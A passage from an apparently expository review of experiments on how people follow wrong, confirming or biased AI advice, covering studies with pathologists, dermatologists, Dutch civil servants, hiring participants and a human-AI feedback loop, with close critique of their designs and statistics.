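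Beck and colleagues also made half of the workers type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error. These workers flagged fewer figures and let more errors through, as one would expect if people avoid extra work. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the others, a difference that disappeared after statistical adjustment. Exchanging one kind of mistake for the other could still be harmful in the benefits officer's case, if wrongly accusing a family does more harm than letting a doubtful claim through.

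Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. About 1,230 of the workers had completed a survey on AI a week earlier. Those who liked AI accepted more wrong figures. The sceptics were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75 and went to the top tenth.

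### Doctors and wrong advice

Rosbach and colleagues studied 28 people who work in pathology, most of them pathologists with over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers used a working model and did not plant any errors. The model did well on about half of the images and made substantial mistakes on the rest.

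An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the level of tumour cells needed for a particular DNA test. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7 per cent, an expert who had been right alone changed to the wrong side of 25 per cent, where the AI's estimate was. This is a share of all estimates, so it can't be compared with the 18 per cent for civilians in the aircraft experiment. The rate must be higher among cases where the expert was right alone and the AI was wrong.

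In another 29 cases, the AI led a participant from the wrong side to the right one. Changes of mind towards the AI therefore did slightly more harm than good at the threshold, even though the average estimate moved closer to the truth. But some of the 38 errors might have happened without the AI. A pathologist who says 23 per cent one week could easily say 27 per cent two weeks later, and no group repeated the task unaided to show how often that happens. (An earlier paper from the same group, on confirmation bias in pathology, belongs with the experiments on advice that matches a user's view.)

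A language model can give reasons and cite sources, which may make a wrong answer more convincing than a bare number would. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone and then saw an answer from CORA, a system in which a language model searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it replies. The doctors rated whether CORA's sources supported its answer and could then revise their own.

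CORA raised the doctors' overall accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. In 48 decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and CORA gave wrong advice. The doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of these, or 35 per cent. Those 17 are also about 18 per cent of all decisions with wrong advice and 2 per cent of all decisions, so a hospital could make the risk sound smaller by quoting a lower but equally accurate figure.

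The citations seemed to make a large difference. Doctors gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only two of 25 when they thought none did. However, Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random. They relied on each doctor's own rating of the sources, and a doctor who already finds an answer persuasive may rate its sources more generously. Wrong answers with convincing sources may also be more plausible to begin with. The instructions told doctors to judge the sources separately from the answer, which reduces the first problem but can't remove it. Showing different doctors the same wrong answer with and without citations would be a better test.

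Telling doctors to ignore citations wouldn't help either. When CORA was right and the doctor was wrong, doctors adopted its answer 77 per cent of the time if they saw support in the sources, and 34 per cent if they didn't. CORA was also right on 93 per cent of the questions for which most of the raters found support, compared with 66 per cent of the others. But because support in the sources is usually a reliable sign, doctors get little warning when it is misleading.

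### Why the rates differ

Some of the variation comes from the choice of denominator, and some from differences between the tasks. The most consistent factor seems to be how hard the advice is to check. Romeo and Conti report that Lyell and Coiera's review reached this conclusion for older systems, and the drop from 82 to 31 per cent in Beck and colleagues' experiment is consistent with it. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds always came last, so practice or fatigue may have contributed. Difficulty also affects whether following wrong advice counts as a mistake, because a user who can't solve a problem alone may be right to follow a good adviser, even though the advice will sometimes be wrong.

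The evidence on time pressure is less clear. Rosbach and colleagues gave their participants a 10-second countdown for half of the images. Wrong advice overturned right judgements in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. The countdown did raise participants' average reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure). Their mistakes after wrong advice were also larger under the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points from the truth instead of 19, but this difference may be due to chance because there were so few cases and the errors varied so widely.

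Experience and confidence seem to reduce reliance. In the pathology experiment, each additional step of roughly five years' experience lowered it by 0.06 on the same scale. But this measure includes reliance on good advice, so the more experienced participants may have been better at spotting errors or just less willing to change their minds. This uncertainty makes the result easier to reconcile with the older finding about pilots, because someone who resists advice on the screen can still miss a problem that no alarm has pointed out.

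Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's finding that people make more automation errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Beck and colleagues found no such effect when they made the first three suggestions all correct or all incorrect. Three tables may be too few, though, to change what someone expects of AI.

Users can accept a larger share of a system's wrong advice and still make fewer mistakes, if the system is wrong less often. Suppose one system is wrong about 200 of 1,000 claims and officers catch half of its errors, so 100 get through. A better system is wrong about 50, but officers have come to trust it and catch only ten, so 40 get through. Because officers now catch a fifth of the system's errors instead of half, there is much less protection against the errors that remain, which is serious if they all affect the same group of families.

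### What planted errors can't show

Experimenters need enough errors to count, so they include far more than most working systems would make. The aircraft advice was wrong half the time, and four of the seven emissions figures that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong. An official who uses software for months may learn which cases it gets wrong, or may stop checking for errors. Researchers can't determine which is more likely from ten rounds in one sitting.

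Asking participants for a first answer can also change the result. Once they have committed to an answer, they may resist wrong advice better than they would at work, where many people see the software's output before forming a view. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that designs like the aircraft experiment also can't detect omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

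Working conditions also matter. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are usually rushed by the number of cases they have, not by a countdown. A doctor can often ask a colleague or order another test, which would catch some errors, but a tired doctor with a full caseload may check less than a volunteer does. It is hard to predict which effect is larger, so I wouldn't use any of these percentages to estimate how often people follow wrong advice at work.

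Planted errors are also usually scattered across cases, unrelated to what the participant believes about the people involved. For example, a plane wrongly labelled as friendly doesn't confirm anyone's prejudice. By contrast, the benefits officer's software might be wrong mainly about migrant families, and the officer might find those errors easy to believe.

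## Experiments on advice that matches what the user already believed

Researchers can test whether people believe advice more readily when it matches their views by keeping the advice the same and varying how well it fits what the user thinks. In some experiments, they change only the name or race of the person the advice is about, so that the same advice fits or contradicts a stereotype. In others, they ask users for their own judgement first, and then give advice that agrees or disagrees with it. The results are hard to interpret because even a sensible person should trust an adviser more when the two of them agree.

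### Three experiments on dismissing a teacher

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to act as board members of a fictional secondary school. Three teachers had finished a trial year, and the board could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate.

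The score and the written evaluation always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, had a good or mixed evaluation, while a colleague who scored 6 or 8 had the poor one. Anyone who dismissed the teacher with the 4 was following the score over the written evaluation. If people defer to software more than to human experts, more of them should have dismissed that teacher when the score came from an algorithm.

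The first experiment tested only that. The second repeated it with new participants and added a test of selective adherence. The teacher with the 4 had a typical Dutch surname for some participants and the surname El Amrani for the others. El Amrani is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, who often face negative stereotypes. The third experiment gave the same task to civil servants.

| Share who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
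|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (605 members of the public) | 11.5% | 11.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Second experiment (904 members of the public) | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Third experiment (1,345 civil servants) | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

None of the three experiments shows automation bias in this sense. In the first two, the source of the score made no detectable difference, and about four in five participants dismissed the teacher with the poor written evaluation. In the third, the civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants.

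The evidence for selective adherence comes from the second experiment and is weak. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 47 dismissed the low-scoring teacher with the Moroccan surname and 35 dismissed the one with the Dutch surname. If the surname made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about four times in 100 in the predicted direction, and about eight times in 100 in either direction. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc left out participants who had not read the task properly, the gap shrank to 9.5 against 7 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

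Nearly all of the gap also came from participants who thought that consultants had produced the scores. The Moroccan surname raised the dismissal rate from 6.2 to 12.9 per cent in that group, and from 10.6 to 11.6 per cent among those who thought the scores came from an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected the opposite, on the theory that people feel freer to act on a prejudice when a neutral-looking score supports it. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that people use advice from software more fairly than advice from consultants. But it provides no evidence that software makes selective adherence worse, and the algorithm group alone showed little sign of selective adherence.

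No participant saw a Moroccan-Dutch teacher with a high score or with no score, which is another gap in the design. Some participants may have been more willing to dismiss her whatever her score, which would be discrimination but would not mean they gave the advice extra weight. Researchers could give her an 8 in some of the files to test whether people discount her good scores, and leave out the scores for some participants to test whether the scores add anything to the prejudice.

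### Why the civil servants differed

The civil servants took part in February 2021, weeks after the childcare benefits scandal had led the Dutch government to resign. A third of them named the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it had made officials wary of both algorithms and discrimination. They consider two other explanations possible but less likely. Professional training might help civil servants set prejudice aside, or the participants might have given the answers they thought looked best, especially since a panel with links to the government had invited them.

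The scandal is a reasonable explanation for the distrust of the algorithm. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent followed the consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This supports the explanation only weakly, because any real difference is harder to detect in a smaller group.

Distrust of algorithms can't explain the result for surnames, because civil servants were also less likely to dismiss the Moroccan-Dutch teacher when consultants had produced the score (7.1 against 10.7 per cent). Either the scandal had made them more careful about discrimination in general, or they guessed what the experiment was about. We can't tell which without a group of civil servants who did the task before the scandal. The effect may also fade if the scandal caused it, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc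 say they can't tell how long it lasts.

### Risk scores for defendants

Earlier experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, published in 2019, come closer to showing what the advice itself adds. As Alon-Barkat and Busuioc summarise them, members of the public read details of arrests in the United States and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend, with or without an algorithm's risk assessment. Participants followed the algorithm more closely when it predicted high risk for a black defendant or low risk for a white one. Green and Chen called this "disparate interactions".

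Alon-Barkat and Busuioc object that the comparison was only with people who received no advice. A human expert's number might have had the same effect, as their own second experiment suggests. The objection matters for whether algorithms affect people differently than human experts do, but it matters less to an office deciding whether to introduce a score, because the alternative there is often no score.

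The effect may not be large in every setting, since people who ignore advice cannot follow it selectively. In another experiment from 2019, by Nina Grgić-Hlača and two colleagues, participants hardly changed their predictions after seeing an algorithm's, even when they could earn money for being right or learned that the algorithm was very accurate.

### Why a sensible user trusts advice that agrees

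In the earlier example, the benefits officer was right 70 per cent of the time and the software, judging independently, 80 per cent. The software's verdict is 90 per cent likely to be right when the two agree, but only 63 per cent when they disagree. An officer who trusts the software more when it agrees is therefore making good use of the only evidence available.

The better the officer, the larger this difference should be. If the officer is right about 90 claims in 100, the same software is right in only 31 per cent of disagreements. Good judges should therefore be more sceptical of advice that contradicts them. (All this assumes independent errors.)

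The same reasoning can turn a prejudice into an unequal decision without any further error. Someone who wrongly believes that black defendants are much more likely to reoffend will find a high score for a black defendant more credible than a low one, and may be weighing the score correctly given that belief. The result is just as bad for the defendant as when someone accepts the scores that suit them and finds excuses to reject the rest, but the remedy is different. Accurate figures about reoffending might correct the false belief, but they would do little for someone who makes excuses.

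Confirmation bias in the strict sense means giving more weight to advice that agrees with the user, or less to advice that disagrees, than the user's own beliefs justify. To detect it, a researcher needs to know how much weight was justified, and most of the experiments on professional judgement have no standard for judging this.

### Diagnoses that the AI confirms or contradicts

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental health professionals and psychology students a written case and asked for a preliminary diagnosis. Participants then saw a recommendation from a mock AI system that sorts patients for treatment. They trusted the recommendation more, and were more inclined to accept it, when it matched their own diagnosis. Participants who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that did not match their diagnosis.

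Bashkirova and Krpan call this confirmation bias, but by the arithmetic above, we would expect the same behaviour from people who are usually right. The finding on expertise fits this explanation especially well if those who claimed expertise really had it. If they were merely overconfident, their scepticism was misplaced, but because they overrated themselves, not because they weighed the advice badly. Accepting advice that matches one's own diagnosis also can't make the diagnosis worse, because it stays the same.

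*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that measured confidence as well as choices. The 81 participants, most of them under 35, read eight descriptions of symptoms and picked one of three diagnoses for each. They rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and then heard a recorded "AI" recommendation, which the researchers had scripted to agree with them half of the time. Participants changed their diagnosis in 148 of 324 cases (46 per cent) when the recommendation contradicted them, and in four of 324 when it agreed.

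Participants gave up their own view nearly half the time, so they did not seem very attached to it. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that these changes of view alone could reflect deference to the AI, and they base their argument for confirmation bias mainly on confidence. Agreement from the AI raised confidence by 0.96 points, while contradiction lowered it by only 0.09. They argue that someone equally open to both kinds of evidence would lose about as much confidence after a contradiction as they gain after agreement.

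That isn't so when people can change their answer. In the officer's case, agreement raises confidence from 70 to 90 per cent. After a contradiction, the officer should switch and be 63 per cent sure of the new answer. Confidence in whichever answer the officer prefers therefore rises by 20 points after agreement and falls by seven after contradiction, even though the officer has weighed both verdicts correctly.

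Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also looked separately at participants who kept their diagnosis. Those whom the AI had contradicted lost 0.36 points of confidence, still much less than others gained when the AI agreed with them. But participants who kept their diagnosis after a contradiction probably found the recommendation unconvincing, so they had little reason to lose much confidence. Confirmation bias may explain part of the asymmetry, but this design can't isolate it.

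The experiment mainly compared two voices. Half of the recommendations came in a human-like voice, with breaths and hesitations, and half in a flat, mechanical one. Participants found the human-like voice warmer and more trustworthy, but the voice made no detectable difference to their choices, their confidence or the time they took. Using a mechanical voice therefore seems unlikely to do much to prevent unwarranted agreement.

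### Pathologists and the AI's estimates

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, tried to rule out the simpler explanations. Their data apparently come from the pathology experiment described earlier, in which 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells, first alone and then with an AI's help. To study false confirmation, they kept only cases in which the final estimate was more than five percentage points from the true value.

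Rosbach and colleagues began with cases in which the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the expert's final estimate were all too high or all too low. For every additional point between the first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was 0.61 points further from the AI's. Experts' final estimates were therefore closer to the AI's when their first estimates had been closer to it. They point out that this could happen without confirmation bias. An expert who always moved 39 per cent of the way towards the AI's estimate would produce the same result.

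Rosbach and colleagues therefore checked whether experts gave more weight to AI estimates close to their own. When the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate, it had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate, and the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.25. When it was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Experts were also more confident when the AI's estimate was close to theirs, averaging 3.87 on a five-point scale compared with 3.24 when it was not. The researchers conclude that the AI had triggered confirmation bias.

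The selection of cases weakens this conclusion. Suppose the true figure is 30 per cent, an expert first said 50, and the AI's estimate is 30. If the expert adopts the AI's figure, the case drops out of the analysis because the final estimate is right. If the expert stays near 50, the case remains and counts as evidence that distant advice had little weight. Now suppose the AI's estimate is 45. An expert who adopts it is still wrong and stays in the analysis, while one who moves to 32 drops out. The selection therefore removes cases in which experts followed distant but correct advice, and cases in which they rejected close but wrong advice and reached a nearly correct figure. This could produce a difference in weight between close and distant advice even if the experts treated all advice alike.

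A simpler measure, the share of the distance that experts moved toward the AI's estimate, shows a much smaller difference on the same cases, with 0.55 for close advice and 0.49 for distant advice. Even if the difference is real, it might be reasonable. When an AI's estimate is 40 points from a pathologist's own, that suggests one of them has badly misread the image, and an experienced pathologist may have good grounds for suspecting the AI.

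A countdown increased general reliance on the AI, but it weakened the link between the AI's closeness to the user's first estimate and the final estimate, from 0.65 to 0.56. Rosbach and colleagues had predicted that time pressure would strengthen confirmation bias, because people in a hurry fall back on what they already believe. They suggest that automation bias overshadowed confirmation bias.

These may be the same finding. If people move further towards the AI's estimate whatever it suggests, their final estimates depend less on where they started, and the link weakens automatically. Rosbach and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of close and distant advice separately for rushed and unrushed cases, which would have been a more direct test. The safer conclusion is that hurried experts relied more on the AI, but whether they also became less biased towards agreement is unknown.

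### Errors that survive because the AI agrees

False confirmation can do harm even when users give the advice appropriate weight. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, Rosenbacke (2025) asked 11 doctors at three Swedish hospitals to predict which of ten young children would have recurrent ear infections. The doctors judged each child alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with an explanation of how much weight the AI gave to each risk factor. They were told that the algorithm had passed validation and met national guidelines, but its predictions were right for only six of the ten children.

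| Doctors' accuracy | Alone | With the AI's prediction | With the explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 110 judgements | 50% | 53% | 57% |
| AI right (66 judgements) | 53% | 67% | 79% |
| AI wrong (44 judgements) | 45% | 32% | 25% |

The explanations made doctors more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. When the AI made the same mistake as a doctor, the doctor hardly ever changed their answer. In interviews during the task, doctors spoke as though the AI's agreement proved them right, and Rosenbacke attributes this to confirmation bias.

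But even an unbiased doctor would have little reason to change a yes-or-no answer when an apparently validated system had just given the same one. To show that agreement made doctors less likely to correct these errors, the study would have needed a group who reconsidered their answers without any AI. The task was also very hard. Seven of the ten children did have recurrent infections, so a doctor who answered "yes" every time would have been right more often than both the AI and the average doctor in the study.

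Rosenbacke puts false confirmation at over two thirds of all errors, but the accuracy figures point to a smaller share. Doctors working alone were wrong in 24 of the 44 judgements that the AI got wrong. They made 47 errors in the final round, so false confirmation can account for at most about half of them. The higher figure would fit if it included cases in which doctors abandoned a correct answer because of the AI's advice.

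False confirmation would still be a serious problem for anyone who plans to use AI as a second opinion, even at half of all errors. The philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose that a doctor should consult a second human only when the AI's conclusion differs significantly from the doctor's own. Karin Jongsma and Martin Sand want a second human opinion either way. In *AI and XAI second opinion* (2024), Rosenbacke and three co-authors argue that the choice depends on how common false confirmation is, because under Kempt and Nagel's rule no second human would check those errors.

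Doctors do not reliably correct their errors when an AI disagrees with them. In a study of dermatologists diagnosing melanoma, Wies and colleagues counted 359 cases in which the doctor was wrong and the AI was right. The doctor's final diagnosis was still wrong in 170 of these cases when the AI gave only its verdict, and in 160 when it also gave an explanation. Many doctors evidently gave contrary advice too little weight, for whatever reason. The best-performing doctors made 26 errors in total without the AI and 38 with it.

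Counting shared errors also reveals little about what the AI caused, because the same cases often mislead both doctors and AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) compared consultations in which doctors saw the AI's suggestions with others in which the system generated suggestions but hid them. When the AI was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57 per cent) if they saw its suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40 per cent) if they didn't. The difference was not statistically significant. If it is real, the AI caused less than a third of the matching errors in consultations where its suggestion was visible, though in the rest its agreement may have removed a reason for doctors to reconsider.

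### When the user and the system neglect the same fact

Base-rate neglect, a bias not tied to a particular case or group, is the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is, as when someone with a cough suspects a rare disease. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an AI encourages this tendency. In the online experiment, 46 people in the United Kingdom decided whether 120 sets of symptoms indicated a common cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe, with only six locally acquired cases.

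For half of the cases, the advice came from a model trained on equal numbers of each disease, and for the rest, from a model trained mostly on dengue. The researchers chose cases so that each model was right exactly half of the time. Advice from the dengue-heavy model roughly doubled participants' odds of choosing dengue over a cold. As the trials went on, they also chose dengue more often before seeing that model's advice, whereas with the balanced model they chose it less often.

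von Felten and colleagues interpret this as the human and the AI bias reinforcing each other. They saw little neglect of dengue's rarity at the start, since participants chose it less often than a cold. But participants still gave roughly 63 dengue diagnoses for every 100 colds, which is far too many for a disease with six local cases. On that view there was plenty of neglect for the AI to build on.

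A more charitable explanation for the rise is that participants may have reasonably suspected an outbreak after seeing a screening tool diagnose dengue again and again. They also didn't accept the model's advice blindly. When they were wrong and the dengue-heavy model was right, they switched to its answer only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the balanced model. They seem to have noticed a problem with the dengue-heavy model but still picked up some of its tendency to diagnose dengue.

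### Designs that could separate bias from sound updating

If users know how accurate a piece of advice is and state a probability before and after receiving it, researchers can calculate how far their estimates should have moved. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish primary care doctors to judge cases of suspected urinary tract infection before and after receiving a diagnostic signal. Some doctors read that the signal was an AI prediction and others that it was a dipstick, a routine urine test, but its accuracy was the same either way. A doctor who changes their estimate by the right amount when the signal agrees with them but too little when it contradicts them is showing confirmation bias. If doctors make too small a change only when the signal is labeled as AI, the cause is distrust of the AI.

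By recording probabilities, researchers can also detect a general reluctance to use AI advice that simple choices would not show. If Agarwal and colleagues had recorded only whether their radiologists changed their diagnoses, they might have mistaken a general tendency to give AI advice too little weight for attachment to first impressions.

When advice agrees with what users already believed, there is often no change to observe, but researchers can also ask users how much the advice influenced them. *Understanding Physician’s Perspectives on AI in Health Care* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which the level of clinical risk, the information about the AI and the AI's result could vary as a case unfolded. The participants, 420 American doctors in family or internal medicine, considered an invented patient with symptoms of depression or attention deficit hyperactivity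 disorder. The researchers compared the doctors' assessments before and after the AI's recommendation, and also asked how much it had influenced them. A doctor might report a strong influence without having changed the diagnosis, which would suggest that the AI had made them surer. But people are often poor judges of what influenced them, so researchers need to check these reports against behaviour.

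A better test would be whether users keep looking for evidence after the AI agrees with them. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found that participants took an average of 2.7 seconds to confirm their diagnosis after the AI agreed, and 6.0 seconds to decide after it disagreed. Some of that difference is sensible, because agreement leaves less to think about. But suppose the benefits officer's file contained an invoice proving the first impression wrong, and the software endorsed that impression for some officers and gave no verdict to others. If the officers with the endorsement opened the invoice less often, even when they knew the software was barely more accurate than guessing, sound updating could not easily explain the difference.

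## Experiments on users of a biased system

A biased system can make its users' decisions more biased by amplifying a bias they already have, or by leading them to follow its recommendations instead of their own judgement. Suppose officers at two benefits offices repeatedly choose which of two equally doubtful claims to investigate, one from a migrant family and one from another family. One office chooses the migrant family 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. Both then adopt software that favours investigating migrant families. If the first office's rate rises to 90 per cent and the second's only to 55, the software has amplified a prejudice. If both rates rise to 90 per cent, the officers' earlier views made no difference. Recruiting less prejudiced officers would help in the first case but not in the second.

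### Shortlists that follow the advice in either direction

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with a hiring task. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people in the United States, who read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three men to interview. Two applicants were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's experimental group. Names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student association, signalled each applicant's background. These four applicants were about equally qualified, according to 40 other people who rated their work histories. The fifth was clearly unqualified. The researchers discarded any decision that included him, so every remaining shortlist had two men from one racial or ethnic group and one from the other.

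Participants made their first decision without advice. For the other three, a simulated AI gave balanced, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, in random order. When moderately biased, it favoured White applicants at the same rates as three real language models had, or reversed those rates. When severely biased, it recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other.

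| Whom the advice favoured | White majority on the shortlist, high-status jobs | White majority on the shortlist, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 49% | 41% |
| Neither group | 49% | 54% |
| White applicants, moderately | 75% | 70% |
| White applicants, severely | 90% | 85% |
| Other applicants, moderately | 25% | 23% |
| Other applicants, severely | 9% | 14% |

Without advice, or with balanced advice, participants showed no significant preference for either group. With biased advice, up to 90 per cent of their shortlists favoured the same group as the advice. When severely biased advice favoured White applicants for high-status jobs, each White applicant had about a 95 per cent chance of an interview, and each other applicant about 55 per cent.

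The common stereotype in the United States associates White people with high-status jobs and other groups with low-status ones. If the advice had worked by amplifying that stereotype, participants should have followed it more readily when it fitted. Severe advice that fitted the stereotype got its way in 90 per cent of shortlists for high-status jobs and 86 per cent for low-status ones. For severe advice that opposed the stereotype, the figures were 91 and 85 per cent. Selective adherence would have produced a gap between the two. (Wilson and colleagues' own labels obscure this comparison slightly. For low-status jobs, they call moderate advice in favour of White applicants "congruent" with stereotypes, but severe advice in the same direction "incongruent".)

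The participants held stereotypes. They took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when two categories share a key. On average, they associated White people with high status more easily than they did Black, Asian or Hispanic people. In a questionnaire, they also rated White people as more competent than Black or Hispanic people. But neither measure helped predict their shortlists, with or without advice. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and it could have missed a modest effect because there were so many combinations of job, group and advice.

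These results are evidence against the idea that the system simply amplified users' own biases, at least in this task. Participants showed little bias when choosing without advice, they followed advice against the stereotype as readily as advice that fitted it, and those with stronger stereotypes did not respond differently. Employers may be more biased than these participants. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2004 field experiment in which résumés with White-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Their own participants could have guessed that the study was about discrimination, because the résumés referred to race so openly, and may have taken care to choose evenly when they had no advice.

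The task also made the advice easy to follow. Participants had to make an uneven choice among four equally good applicants, so they could use the recommendation to break the tie without seeming to pass over a better applicant. An employer who did this would still discriminate, because the recommendations would keep favouring the same group. But a recruiter who sees real differences between applicants has more reason to reject the advice, so 90 per cent is probably close to the highest rate at which people would follow it.

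The advice still influenced participants who thought poorly of it. Among those who rated its quality as poor, severe advice against White applicants for high-status jobs lowered the chance of a White majority by 45 percentage points. Among those who called the advice unimportant, severe advice shifted choices by only 4 points on average when it matched the stereotype, but by 49 points when it contradicted the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar prejudice more easily than an unfamiliar one. These groups were small, and participants rated the advice after making their decisions, so the ratings may partly reflect those decisions.

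Some participants took the implicit association test before screening applicants. Wilson and colleagues report that this could raise the selection of applicants who defied the stereotype by 13 per cent. For high-status jobs, preference for Black and Hispanic applicants rose by about 13 percentage points. Preference for Asian applicants changed in low-status jobs instead, where it fell by a similar amount. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The pattern also combines decisions made with and without AI advice, and Wilson and colleagues report no significant effect on how closely people followed the AI. Taking the test first may have changed whom people chose without making them more resistant to biased advice. Participants may also have guessed from the test what the researchers were looking for.

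### Professionals who followed neither system closely

In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, professionals relied on the advice much less. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Members of the public had already done sums for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Each professional saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

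One group of professionals decided without a system. Another used a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third used a "generic" system that took both into account. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. When they decided alone, they favoured women over men with similar profiles. This preference disappeared when they used the fair system and became a preference for men when they used the generic one. The fair system did not remove their bias in favour of German applicants.

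The equal rates at which the professionals followed the two systems are weaker evidence against human oversight than they seem, because the professionals hardly followed either one. Even when a system graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Ignoring the advice would give about 50 per cent, so there was little room for a difference between the systems. Gaudeul and colleagues attribute the low rates to algorithm aversion, since most participants would have earned more by always following the advice. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, cites the equal rates as a sign that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. The reversal for women is stronger evidence, because it shows that even a weak influence can change which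 group is at a disadvantage.

Gaudeul and colleagues also asked the professionals beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred. These preferences affected their choices by the same amount whether they used either system or none. The system's effect therefore seems to have been added to the effect of the user's own preferences. Suppose one recruiter chooses the man in 60 per cent of evenly matched pairs and another in 40 per cent. If a system that favours men raises both figures by five points, they become 65 and 45 per cent, and the gap stays at 20 points. The gap would widen if the system amplified the recruiters' own preferences, and close if it replaced them.

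The same arithmetic helps assess a claim in the paper's conclusion, that professionals followed the generic system more often when its preferences matched their own. In the invented example, the first recruiter agrees with the system in 65 per cent of pairs and the second in 45 per cent, although it has influenced them equally. A higher rate of agreement is therefore not evidence that people use the advice selectively. The measure of preferences also has a weakness. The researchers showed the professionals a table of their own stated preferences before they chose, which may have encouraged all three groups to act consistently with what they had said.

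It is hard to know why these participants followed the advice so much less than those in the American experiment. They were professionals, they had money at stake, and they chose between applicants with visible differences. Any of these could have made them more independent. The two experiments also measured reliance in different ways.

### How a slight human bias grew inside a model

The hiring experiments measured decisions that people made while they could see the AI's advice. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether a biased system also changes the judgements people make before they see its advice. Their experiments had 1,401 participants in total, but the main one had only 50 at each stage.

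In the first stage, participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" for 53 per cent. Most of this slight bias came from the first quarter of the task, so participants seem to have corrected themselves with practice.

Glickman and Sharot then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers. When they gave it new sets of faces, it labelled 65 per cent of them as more sad. The bias grew because the human answers were noisy, with only 63 per cent correct. When the model was unsure, it could improve its score by guessing the more common answer, like the classifier that labelled every female healthcare worker a nurse. To test this, the researchers trained the model on random labels, 53 per cent of which were "more sad", and it gave that answer every time.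 When they instead trained it on correct labels, switching just enough to make 53 per cent of them "more sad", its bias stayed at three percentage points.

Next, 50 new people did the task alone and then with the classifier. By the end of their solo practice, they showed no overall bias, calling 49.9 per cent of the sets more sad. In the main task, they answered first, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. They changed it in 33 per cent of cases when the AI disagreed and almost never when it agreed. Their first answers also drifted towards the AI's. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 51 per cent in the first block of trials to 61 per cent in the last, and averaged 56 per cent. Participants gave these answers before seeing the AI's answer to the same set, so they were not just copying it.

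For comparison, Glickman and Sharot replaced the classifier with people who had studied the first group's answers. These human advisers chose "more sad" for 55 per cent of new sets. Participants who saw the advisers' answers changed their own in only 11 per cent of disagreements and developed no detectable bias.

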